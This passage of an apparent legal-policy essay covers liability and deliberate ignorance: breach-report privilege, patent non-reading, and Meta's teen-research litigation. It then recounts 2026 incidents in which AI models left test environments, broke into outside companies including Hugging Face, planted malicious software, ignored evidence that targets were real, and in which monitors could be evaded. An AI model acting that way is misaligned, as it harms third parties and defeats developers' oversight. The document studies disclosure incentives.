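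Many players chose not to look, even though nobody could sue them in the original game and nobody could even identify them in the double-blind version. Some managers would probably do the same under any liability rule, because a bad result would force them either to give up a profitable product or to admit to themselves that they were hurting people. The Brush Wellman executives who seem to have sincerely trusted the old beryllium limit may have been protecting themselves in this way.

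Someone who fears only lawsuits should be willing to run a study if the result can stay secret, while someone who wants to avoid guilt should refuse even then, because the result would still trouble them. DuPont tested PFOA for decades but told the public little about what it found, which fits a fear of lawsuits or lost sales much better than a wish not to know. Its 1991 refusal to fund more research fits either motive.

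At GM the two motives are harder to separate. In 2014 the company recalled millions of cars, many of them for a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least thirteen deaths. Viscusi found no sign in GM's 315-page investigation that anyone had systematically analyzed the switch's safety, and attributes this to the enormous verdicts against carmakers that had done such analyses. GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect", which suggests it was worried about how its documents would look in court. But employees in safety meetings also made what they called the "GM salute", folding their arms and pointing at other people. Like the players who shared a decision, they were avoiding personal responsibility, and they might have done so even if no document could reach a jury.

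A safe harbor would reduce only the fear of lawsuits. Requiring a test and sending the result directly to the people who decide would counter both motives, because nobody could choose not to look. In the pooled experiments, people behaved more generously when they received the information without having to ask for it.

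## What staff and lawyers in technology firms report

Fear of liability can change what a company studies only if it reaches the people who plan and write up the work, and it usually reaches them through a lawyer. For technology firms, there is unusually direct evidence of what those lawyers advise. Lawyers who handle security breaches have described their methods in interviews, researchers have answered surveys about reading patents, and courts have examined messages in which Meta staff discussed legal advice about their research.

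### Breach investigations with no written report

When hackers break into a company's network, the company often calls a lawyer first. The lawyer hires a forensic firm to find out how the hackers got in and what they took, partly hoping to keep the firm's findings out of discovery. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

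Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list everything the client had done wrong.

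Several lawyers particularly wanted to keep security recommendations out of writing. One worried that an investigator would recommend nine improvements and the client would make only three. If hackers later exploited a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, customers could use the list to argue that the company had ignored expert advice. Lawyers who allowed a report usually edited it. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs, and a former investigator recalled negotiating for two or three days because the lawyers didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

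Many of the lawyers blamed a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. Hackers had stolen data on 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired a law firm, and together they hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report explained which defenses had failed and how to fix them. When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one without the prospect of a lawsuit. The court noted that Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach. It also noted that the bank had shared the report with technical staff and managers, who could use it to improve the network, and this sharing made the report harder to keep out of court.

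*Privilege Under Pressure*, by the blogger Dissent (2025), lists three later rulings that also narrowed the protection, and repeats a law firm's advice to assume that communications with forensic firms will not be privileged. One lawyer whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and went without them in at least 75% afterward. This is one person's estimate, but it is a rare example of someone linking a change in what companies record to a particular court decision.

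Investigators said that companies learned less from a breach when they had no written report. Reading out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow is impractical, and the employees who hear a spoken briefing may soon leave the company. A year later, nobody can easily check whether the company followed the advice. Technical staff also have no document to help them persuade senior managers to pay for better security. Some lawyers thought that a spoken briefing or a lawyer's summary was enough, but investigators complained that lawyers often got the technical details wrong.

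Lawyers were least willing to allow a report when a company's security was very poor, so written findings were often scarcest at the companies with the most to learn. Insurers could have compared many breaches to find out which precautions work, but they almost never received the investigators' written findings. One insurance broker said lawyers would show slides to insurers but not let them take photographs.

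Legal advice had less effect on whether companies looked for weaknesses. Most interviewees thought companies still had good reason to test their security before a breach, even though the results are hard to keep out of court, because preventing an attack matters much more than avoiding an awkward document. The federal judges who refused to protect a cruise company's routine safety reviews from disclosure in 1992 made the same assumption. But lawyers softened the results of these tests. One lawyer received an alarming assessment and told the security firm to leave it as a draft.

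Lawyers could also limit the investigation after a breach. Some hired a forensic firm that had never worked for the client, since an existing relationship had counted against Capital One. Investigators said this slowed them down because they had to learn the client's network during the attack. They were also wary of suggesting tests the lawyers hadn't requested, because they depended on the same law firms for future business.

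Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are or what causes them. They did not interview companies' general counsel or compare later attacks on companies that had received a report with attacks on those that had not. Their interviewees also had commercial interests. Lawyers who emphasize privilege can keep control of an investigation, and forensic firms can use their recommendations to sell more services. Still, the lawyers had little to gain by admitting that they discouraged written reports, and investigators independently described the same practice. The evidence that lawyers keep findings unwritten is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this leads to more breaches.

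The interviews are several years old, but lawyers still give this advice. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, which a trade journal republished in January 2026, tells companies to prioritize privilege from the start of a breach investigation. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigators' work even when no lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. Investigators could then write candidly without depriving customers of the facts. The same balance matters when an AI developer reviews how a model got out of its test environment.

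### Telling engineers not to read patents

In patent law, legal advice mainly affects whether people look at patents. A company that uses a patented invention without permission is liable even if it has never heard of the patent. But a US court can award up to three times the usual damages if the infringement was willful, which normally requires that the company knew about the patent. Suppose a phone maker owes $10 million for using somebody else's antenna design. If one of its engineers had read the patent beforehand, it might have to pay $30 million. The lawyers Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri, quoted by Stanford Law School, wrote that "ignorance is bliss" for a potential infringer.

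The rules on willfulness have changed twice since 2000. Until 2007, a company that knew of a patent had a duty to take care not to infringe it, and often paid a lawyer for a written opinion. That year, a federal appeals court replaced the duty with a test that was harder for patent owners to meet. Seaman's *Willful Patent Infringement and Enhanced Damages After In Re Seagate* explains that the owner had to prove at least "objective recklessness". A company could usually avoid tripled damages by presenting a reasonable defense at trial, even if it had not thought of that defense when it infringed.

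The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this test in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016). Courts now consider what the company knew and intended at the time, so a defense its lawyers devise later may not help. The patent owner has to show only that willfulness is more likely than not, where it once needed clear and convincing evidence. Even then, judges don't have to triple the damages, and the Court said they should generally do so only in egregious cases. *3 Ways for Engineers to Avoid Willful Infringement*, published by Patsnap, which sells patent search tools, describes a common worry among patent professionals that letting engineers use such tools could make their employer liable for willful infringement.

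The advice to avoid reading patents predates *Halo*, which made it riskier to know about one. Sandrik's *An Empirical Study* says that companies and lawyers have for decades told engineers and researchers to ignore patents. If lawyers adjusted their advice to the size of the risk, they should have relaxed it after the 2007 ruling lowered that risk and tightened it after *Halo* raised it in 2016. They may instead pass the advice on out of habit, whatever the current rule is. A survey repeated before and after each ruling could have tested whether the advice changed.

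The best available figure comes from a survey by the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette. According to Stanford Law School, 37% of the researchers in electronics and software said they had been told not to read patents. This shows that many of the people who design products receive this advice, but not how many follow it. Respondents who had read patents against instructions might not want to admit it.

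Engineers might not read patents even if nobody told them not to. Kaplan (2003), in *Patent Disclosure Policy and Willful Infringement Doctrine*, wrote that scientists and engineers seldom, if ever, consult patents in their work. Kaplan suspected that the willfulness rule was partly responsible and wanted to abolish it, but engineers have other good reasons not to read patents. Lawyers write them in broad and often obscure language, and most applications stay secret for 18 months. An engineer who is told not to read patents loses little if textbooks and other people's code are more useful.

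Ouellette also found that researchers in electronics and software worried more about willful infringement than those in biotechnology and chemistry, although the same law applies to all of them. This may be because chemical companies have more reason to search patents despite the legal risk. A chemist can search for a particular molecule, but a programmer would struggle to find every patent that might cover a piece of software. If so, the threat of tripled damages has the most influence in fields where engineers would have learned the least from patents.

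Ignorance also protects a patent infringer much less than it protects the floor sealant company. A patent owner can often prove its case by buying the product and taking it apart, without the infringer's own research. It can also send the infringer a letter about the patent, so that the infringer can no longer claim not to know. The phone maker saves at most the extra $20 million by not reading patents, and still owes the first $10 million.

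Courts may also count a policy of not reading patents as willful blindness. In 2019, Judge Rodney Gilstrap of the federal court in eastern Texas let Motiva Patents pursue such a claim against HTC. Motiva alleged that HTC's virtual reality headset infringed its patents and that HTC had a policy against reading other companies' patents. *Enhancing Patent Damages* proposes going further by letting courts increase damages when a company recklessly fails to search for patents, taking into account differences between industries. That would reward a drug company for making an easy search without expecting a software company to read thousands of patents.

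### Meta's lawyers and its research on young users

The allegations against Meta concern what it looked for, recorded and disclosed. The District of Columbia sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had violated consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers, then asked for them back, claiming they were privileged. The researchers wrote the messages between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over its effects on young people.

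The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) describes the four documents. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use this against the company. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned legal advice about a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers saw.

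Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and courts in the District also apply this exception to some other serious misconduct. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the exception applied because there was probable cause to believe that the lawyers had advised Meta to obscure its liability while it was being sued. She did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

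In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. A week later, a federal magistrate judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the judge focused on whether anyone had destroyed evidence. Two of the documents concerned changes to the proposal for a study called MYST. Researchers discussed these changes but did not make them. They also talked with Meta's lawyers about redesigning the study, and they did change the slides for the presentation. But Meta had kept the earlier versions, and the judge ordered it to produce them so the people suing could see what had changed.

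A state judge in Los Angeles upheld the privilege three days later. The ruling protected advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" as long as nobody destroyed evidence or concealed it in the lawsuit. Claimants could tell a jury that Meta had not done or published some research, but they could not use the lawyers' advice to explain why. This leaves a gap in the evidence when a lawyer persuades researchers not to start a study, because the conversation stays secret and there are no results to recover. If the lawyer instead persuades them to delete a paragraph, an earlier draft may survive.

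The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta and quotes the Los Angeles ruling, argues that Williams's reasoning could remove privilege from ordinary advice about legal risk. Lawyers routinely warn employees not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and the brief cites a guide called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some of this advice makes documents more accurate. A researcher who finds that unhappy teenagers spend more time on Instagram, for example, has not shown that Instagram made them unhappy. But if the advice is as common as the brief suggests, fear of lawsuits affects what employees write at many companies besides Meta.

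In July 2026, the District's highest court let Williams's orders stand. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion. The court did not find that Meta had committed fraud.

Several states took Meta to trial in federal court in August 2026. They planned to call Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, to testify that the company's lawyers had pushed for changes to research findings. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar this testimony outright. In her view, a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which is not privileged. But she questioned the testimony's relevance, because Sattizahn had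 studied virtual reality and the case was about Facebook and Instagram.

Other evidence at the trial suggested that Meta had studied harm to young users but had not told the public everything it found. Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* reports testimony by Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later returned as a contractor. He said internal research showed that young users had harmful experiences much more often than Meta disclosed. The states also questioned the head of Instagram about publicly promoting a feature that reminds people to take a break. An internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it.

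The researchers' messages to colleagues are probably more reliable than testimony given years later, because the researchers may not have expected a court to read them. But they were reporting what lawyers had told them, and may have misunderstood or exaggerated it. The District also argued that the same researchers had contradicted their messages under oath, but Williams did not have to resolve that dispute. Former employees may have grievances, and the states chose witnesses and documents that helped their case. Meta's reply also doesn't address all the accusations, because a company can keep every finding and still stop a study or reword its conclusions.

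The evidence that Meta's lawyers tried to influence what researchers wrote is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stopped the company from doing research. The MYST study went ahead, and Meta produced seven versions of it in discovery. But a study that the lawyers blocked at the start might have left few traces, so the surviving documents could understate their influence.

Juries had already found against Meta twice that year. On March 24, a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation and the effects of its platforms on children's mental health, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jury found thousands of violations, and the penalties totaled $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used social media compulsively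 as a child. Half was punitive damages, and Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million, or 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jury concluded that Meta and Google's YouTube knew their platforms were likely to be dangerous to children and failed to warn users adequately. Both companies said they would appeal.

The federal trial ended in a settlement on August 26, before a verdict. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* puts the expected payment at $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, such as other platforms accepting similar obligations. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the settlement ended the dispute with 47 states and the District of Columbia, including states outside the original group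 of 29, and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida and many individual claimants can still pursue their own cases.

These outcomes suggest that internal research can be very expensive for a company whose public statements don't match it, but they don't show that Meta would have paid less without the research. None of the cases compared Meta with a similar company that had studied its users less, and the states also objected to the design of its platforms and its collection of children's data. The lawyers gave their advice more than two and a half years before the verdicts, so they may have feared larger or much smaller sums.

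If Meta had published its findings, it could have avoided some of the claims that it misled the public, although it might have attracted other lawsuits. Its settlement with the states now makes it harder for the company to stay silent. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have broad access to company information and can communicate with the states' attorneys general. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Meta could comply by saying less about safety, but the auditor will publish summaries of its own reports.

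## What AI developers found and disclosed about containment failures

The floor sealant company could avoid learning about kidney damage by never running the study, but an AI developer often has the evidence already. To test how well a model can hack, a developer gives it a made-up target inside a closed environment and keeps a transcript of what the model writes and does. Sometimes the model reaches systems its developer meant to keep it out of, which is called a containment failure. If the model then breaks into a real company's systems, the break-in is recorded in the transcript. But a large developer runs these tests many thousands of times, and nobody may ever read that transcript.

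The victim of an intrusion may not notice it, or may struggle to trace it to a test at an AI company, so a developer can expect few claims if it leaves its transcripts unread. If it reads them, it gains actual knowledge and proof of what its model did. An unfavorable animal study leaves much room to dispute what made a particular customer ill, but a transcript can show which system the model entered and what it took.

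Ignorance is also harder to excuse here than in the chemical industry, because another AI model can do most of the work of reading the transcripts. The transcripts exist whether or not the developer reads them, so claimants with grounds to sue could request them in discovery. However, a developer that preferred not to know could delete its transcripts early. EDRM (2026), an organization for legal discovery specialists, asks companies whether their logs could reconstruct such an incident and would "still exist when needed".

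### The intrusion that the victim noticed

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

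OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent. According to a technical report it published in August, an alert on July 19 led its staff to login details belonging to Hugging Face, and they contacted the company the next day. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably soon have traced the incident to OpenAI. OpenAI deserves some credit for going public a day after finding the connection, but its disclosure is weak evidence that developers volunteer bad news.

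The report discloses more about the weeks before the attack. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

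According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages. This looks more like the divided responsibility that Eads and Reuter found in manufacturing companies than like deliberate ignorance. Staff investigated the alerts, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone was thinking about lawsuits when the tests continued. Stopping a test delays research, which could be reason enough to continue.

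OpenAI made a significant admission by publishing the missed warnings. Someone suing it for negligence would want to show that its staff had seen signs of trouble two weeks before the attack and let the tests continue. Hugging Face probably could not have discovered the June alert on its own. OpenAI also wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it had asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings, so it could not be sure of controlling everything that became public.

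OpenAI's report says that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that lawyers who handle data breaches favor. This may allow OpenAI to keep some of the underlying work out of discovery while publishing its conclusions. OpenAI has left for later a separate review of how it responds to such incidents. The report discloses that on-call staff advised in June that there was no need to stop the test, but it doesn't give their reasons.

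Outside pressure may have influenced how much OpenAI published. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. Neither company had then given the exact date of the attack, but the August report gave a timeline accurate to the minute.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

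Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By July 24, Anthropic had found three intrusions, the earliest from April. It notified the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

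Irregular, a testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, Claude entered a real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it.

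The three incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Anthropic could therefore have missed the intrusions earlier without wanting to avoid finding them, because it believed the environments were sealed and checked too little to discover otherwise.

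In its post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the review, so without that review it might never have faced a claim. After finding the intrusions, it could have told only the victims, but it published facts that would help somebody sue it. It wrote that both companies could have checked the connection before testing, monitored the logs during the tests and "reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly". The breach lawyers who told investigators not to put recommendations in writing would probably have cut that passage.

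But Anthropic looked for incidents only after its rival OpenAI's disclosure. The April transcripts had been available for about three months, and finding all three incidents took roughly a day. The disclosure gave Anthropic a good reason to doubt its own test environments. It also made staying silent riskier, because journalists and regulators were likely to ask every other developer whether the same thing had happened there. Both explanations are consistent with a search in late July, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

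Going second also made the news less damaging. Anthropic's post lists several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out and that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic also calls the review "proactive", although the search began in response to another company's incident. Constellation Research asks in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing". A company that promotes itself as careful can benefit from being seen to check. Anthropic also wants developers to agree on a slower pace of development, and incidents like these help its case.

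Anthropic's September disclosure is hard to explain as marketing, since it reported a fourth intrusion, from January, in transcripts that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic found them while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

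Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It now said that Claude had recklessly disregarded considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers edited the evidence in the worst run to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The new explanation is worse for Anthropic's image and also for its legal position, because a contractor shares the blame for the open connection but the model is Anthropic's own product.

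METR might have found the January intrusion anyway, and in the liability models discussed earlier, a firm has less to lose from looking for a hazard that someone else is likely to discover. But Anthropic had helped create that pressure by giving METR broad access to its transcripts and letting employees share confidential information. Anthropic had more control over which findings counted as serious. It reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which leaves room for lesser ones, and its August post mentions models using misconfigured test environments without compromising outside systems.

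### Four developers with the same problem

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. It says it notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considered the breaches at all four companies a single issue, although the companies disclosed them separately. The four companies therefore received similar bad news at about the same time, which makes their choices easier to compare.

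OpenAI reported its incident on August 4. In the same post, it described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models went beyond what the testers allowed. Two of the 19 such events involved an OpenAI model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute announced its findings the same day, so OpenAI could not have kept those findings secret. ComplexDiscovery adds that the institute found no resulting harm and that no model had escaped its test environment.

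Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into an outside service. The Information, a technology publication, had reported the break-in earlier that day, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account once it had the facts. Anthropic had described the same kind of error as a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Meta conceded much less, though its wording may also reflect what it knew at the time.

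Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May until September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google said it had not announced this earlier because its safety measures had worked. Gemini had stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. That difference from some of the other incidents matters, but Gemini was already in the companies' systems by then. Anthropic had disclosed a case in which its own model stopped in much the same way.

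Google informed the victims, and RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that it also informed the federal authorities. It did not tell customers, competitors or the general public. This selective silence fits concern about reputation better than fear that the victims would sue for compensation, although a company may also want to keep incidents from advocacy groups and lawyers looking for a case.

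### What OpenAI left out, and its autumn pause

OpenAI had published some embarrassing findings that involved no outside victim. In a July post about models that work on long tasks, it described internal incidents that led it to pause its staff's use of a new model. But it did not disclose incidents consistently. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organization, reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

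The wiki posts suggest that a company with a vague disclosure standard can stay silent about an incident even when it has just published a long report on a worse one. Staff may have thought the posts too trivial to announce, or they may have hoped nobody would notice. A published threshold would make it easier to tell which next time, because staff would have to decide whether an incident met it.

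OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, it let METR publish weaknesses in its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid detection and found that one major kind of training was not monitored when the researchers began their work. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which said that training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

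In June, staff had allowed a suspicious test to continue. By September, a similar discovery led the company to stop its most important work for eleven days. This probably made its models safer, but it also gives AI developers a reason unrelated to liability not to look for containment failures. A company that finds one may have to halt training while its competitors carry on, and immunity from lawsuits would not change that.

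### What disclosure cost

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the first incidents before going public, according to an official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for the most advanced AI models, including a duty to report serious incidents. A company that must report an incident to a regulator anyway gives up less by also disclosing it publicly.

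This may have encouraged both companies to disclose, but it doesn't explain why they published so much. Google also offers advanced models in Europe but made no public announcement. Like the lead-paint rule, a duty to report can also discourage firms from looking for failures, but Anthropic ran its much larger search after the enforcement date.

After being informed, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details in October, including whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says that each company received two requests and that the Commission had received their replies by November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it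 had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The law has exemptions for research, so the companies might have a defense, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The reported investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that published the most about what their models had done. That would fit a pattern in which disclosure attracts penalties, but the severity of the incidents could also explain it. OpenAI's was the most serious known intrusion, and one of Anthropic's models kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. If the Commission never examined Google's three intrusions, which became public before the October requests, other developers might reasonably conclude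 that saying little is safer.

Anthropic's disclosure also drew questions from Congress. Twenty-two members wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They raised "potential negligence", called for an investigation of the company's "culpability", and asked 17 numbered questions, many about details in Anthropic's own post. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how many times in the past year its models had acted outside their permitted environment. It may not have known, since it had yet to report the results of its larger search.

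Press accounts up to early December mention no criminal inquiry, and no lawsuit or compensation claim by an organization that the models broke into. The victims may have lost too little to justify suing. Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI, which gave it access to a program for security teams, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI. Most of the other victims remain unnamed, so a private settlement could easily have escaped notice. Only a few months have passed, and businesses often take longer than that to sue.

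Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the best-known lawsuit on November 12 in San Francisco, asking the court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies instead on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

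Using those warnings against the companies could lead executives to say less about danger in public. But the nonprofits sued five developers that had disclosed very different amounts, so a company could not have avoided the suit by keeping quiet about its tests. The case also concerns broad predictions about AI, so it gives little indication of what a developer would pay for admitting to a particular intrusion.

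### Who is missing from the record

| Episode | How the developer learned of it | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | An internal alert, then contact with the victim | The victim reported an attack and OpenAI identified itself five days later |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions, from April | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's post on July 30 |
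| OpenAI in Irregular's tests | Irregular says that it notified the relevant developers | OpenAI's post on August 4 |
| Meta in Irregular's tests | Irregular told it | A press report, which Meta confirmed on August 5 |
| Google's three intrusions, May | Irregular told it | A press report, which Google confirmed on September 18 |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion, January | Gathering transcripts for an outside review | Anthropic's post in September |
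| OpenAI's agents on the wiki | Not public | Outside researchers' report on September 4 |

Much of this record goes back to one victim, Hugging Face, noticing an attack. Its investigation helped OpenAI identify its own models' role, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular then reviewed its own work and told other developers. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI's alert on July 19 might have started the same sequence, but Google and Meta might still not know what their models had done.

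Less has been published about other developers. Published accounts describe neither an incident nor a search at SpaceX's AI division. EDRM includes Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, among the companies whose models acted outside their limits in security tests, but that does not establish that Moonshot searched its own transcripts. Google and Meta investigated the incidents that Irregular, an outside tester, brought to them. A company that runs all its own tests would get no such warning. Neither Google nor Meta has published a review on the scale of Anthropic's.

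Reports of searches that found nothing are especially rare. METR (2026), which tests models for several developers, published one in August, saying that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Without such reports, outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that looked and found nothing from one that never looked.

Suppose ten developers run similar tests and six of them have an intrusion somewhere in their transcripts. Three of those six search for it, find it and disclose it. Two of the four developers without an intrusion also search, but announce nothing because they found nothing. The public then sees three developers with a problem and seven that appear to have none, although three of the seven have an intrusion they never looked for. If the two that searched and found nothing said so, only five developers would remain silent, three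 of them with an undiscovered intrusion. Regulators and customers would have better reason to ask those five whether they had looked.

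## Legal duties and protections for AI developers who find a hazard

As of December 2026, no American law clearly requires an AI developer to search stored transcripts of its models' work for hazards. Existing laws mainly govern what the developer must do once it has found one. Suppose a developer has a year of transcripts from its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, most of them unread. Another model could search them in a few days. If an agent had broken into somebody's computer system, the search would probably find it, and the developer would then have an incident to report and perhaps damages to pay.

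### State reporting laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full text. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death or injury
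- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

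None of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could have covered them. Even that clause might not apply, because a model can use an internet connection its developer forgot to close without deceiving anyone.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the law does not define. On an ordinary reading, a developer has not discovered an incident recorded in a transcript it hasn't read. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. The committee may only have worded this loosely, but a deadline that ran from the incident would give developers a reason to search for incidents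 early.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, but state legislators and the governor can receive them, sometimes with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). SB 53 does not keep the reports out of court, so a plaintiff could request the developer's copy in discovery. Congress ruled out such discovery for surveys of dangerous roads. However, the report itself would add little to a claim because it needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

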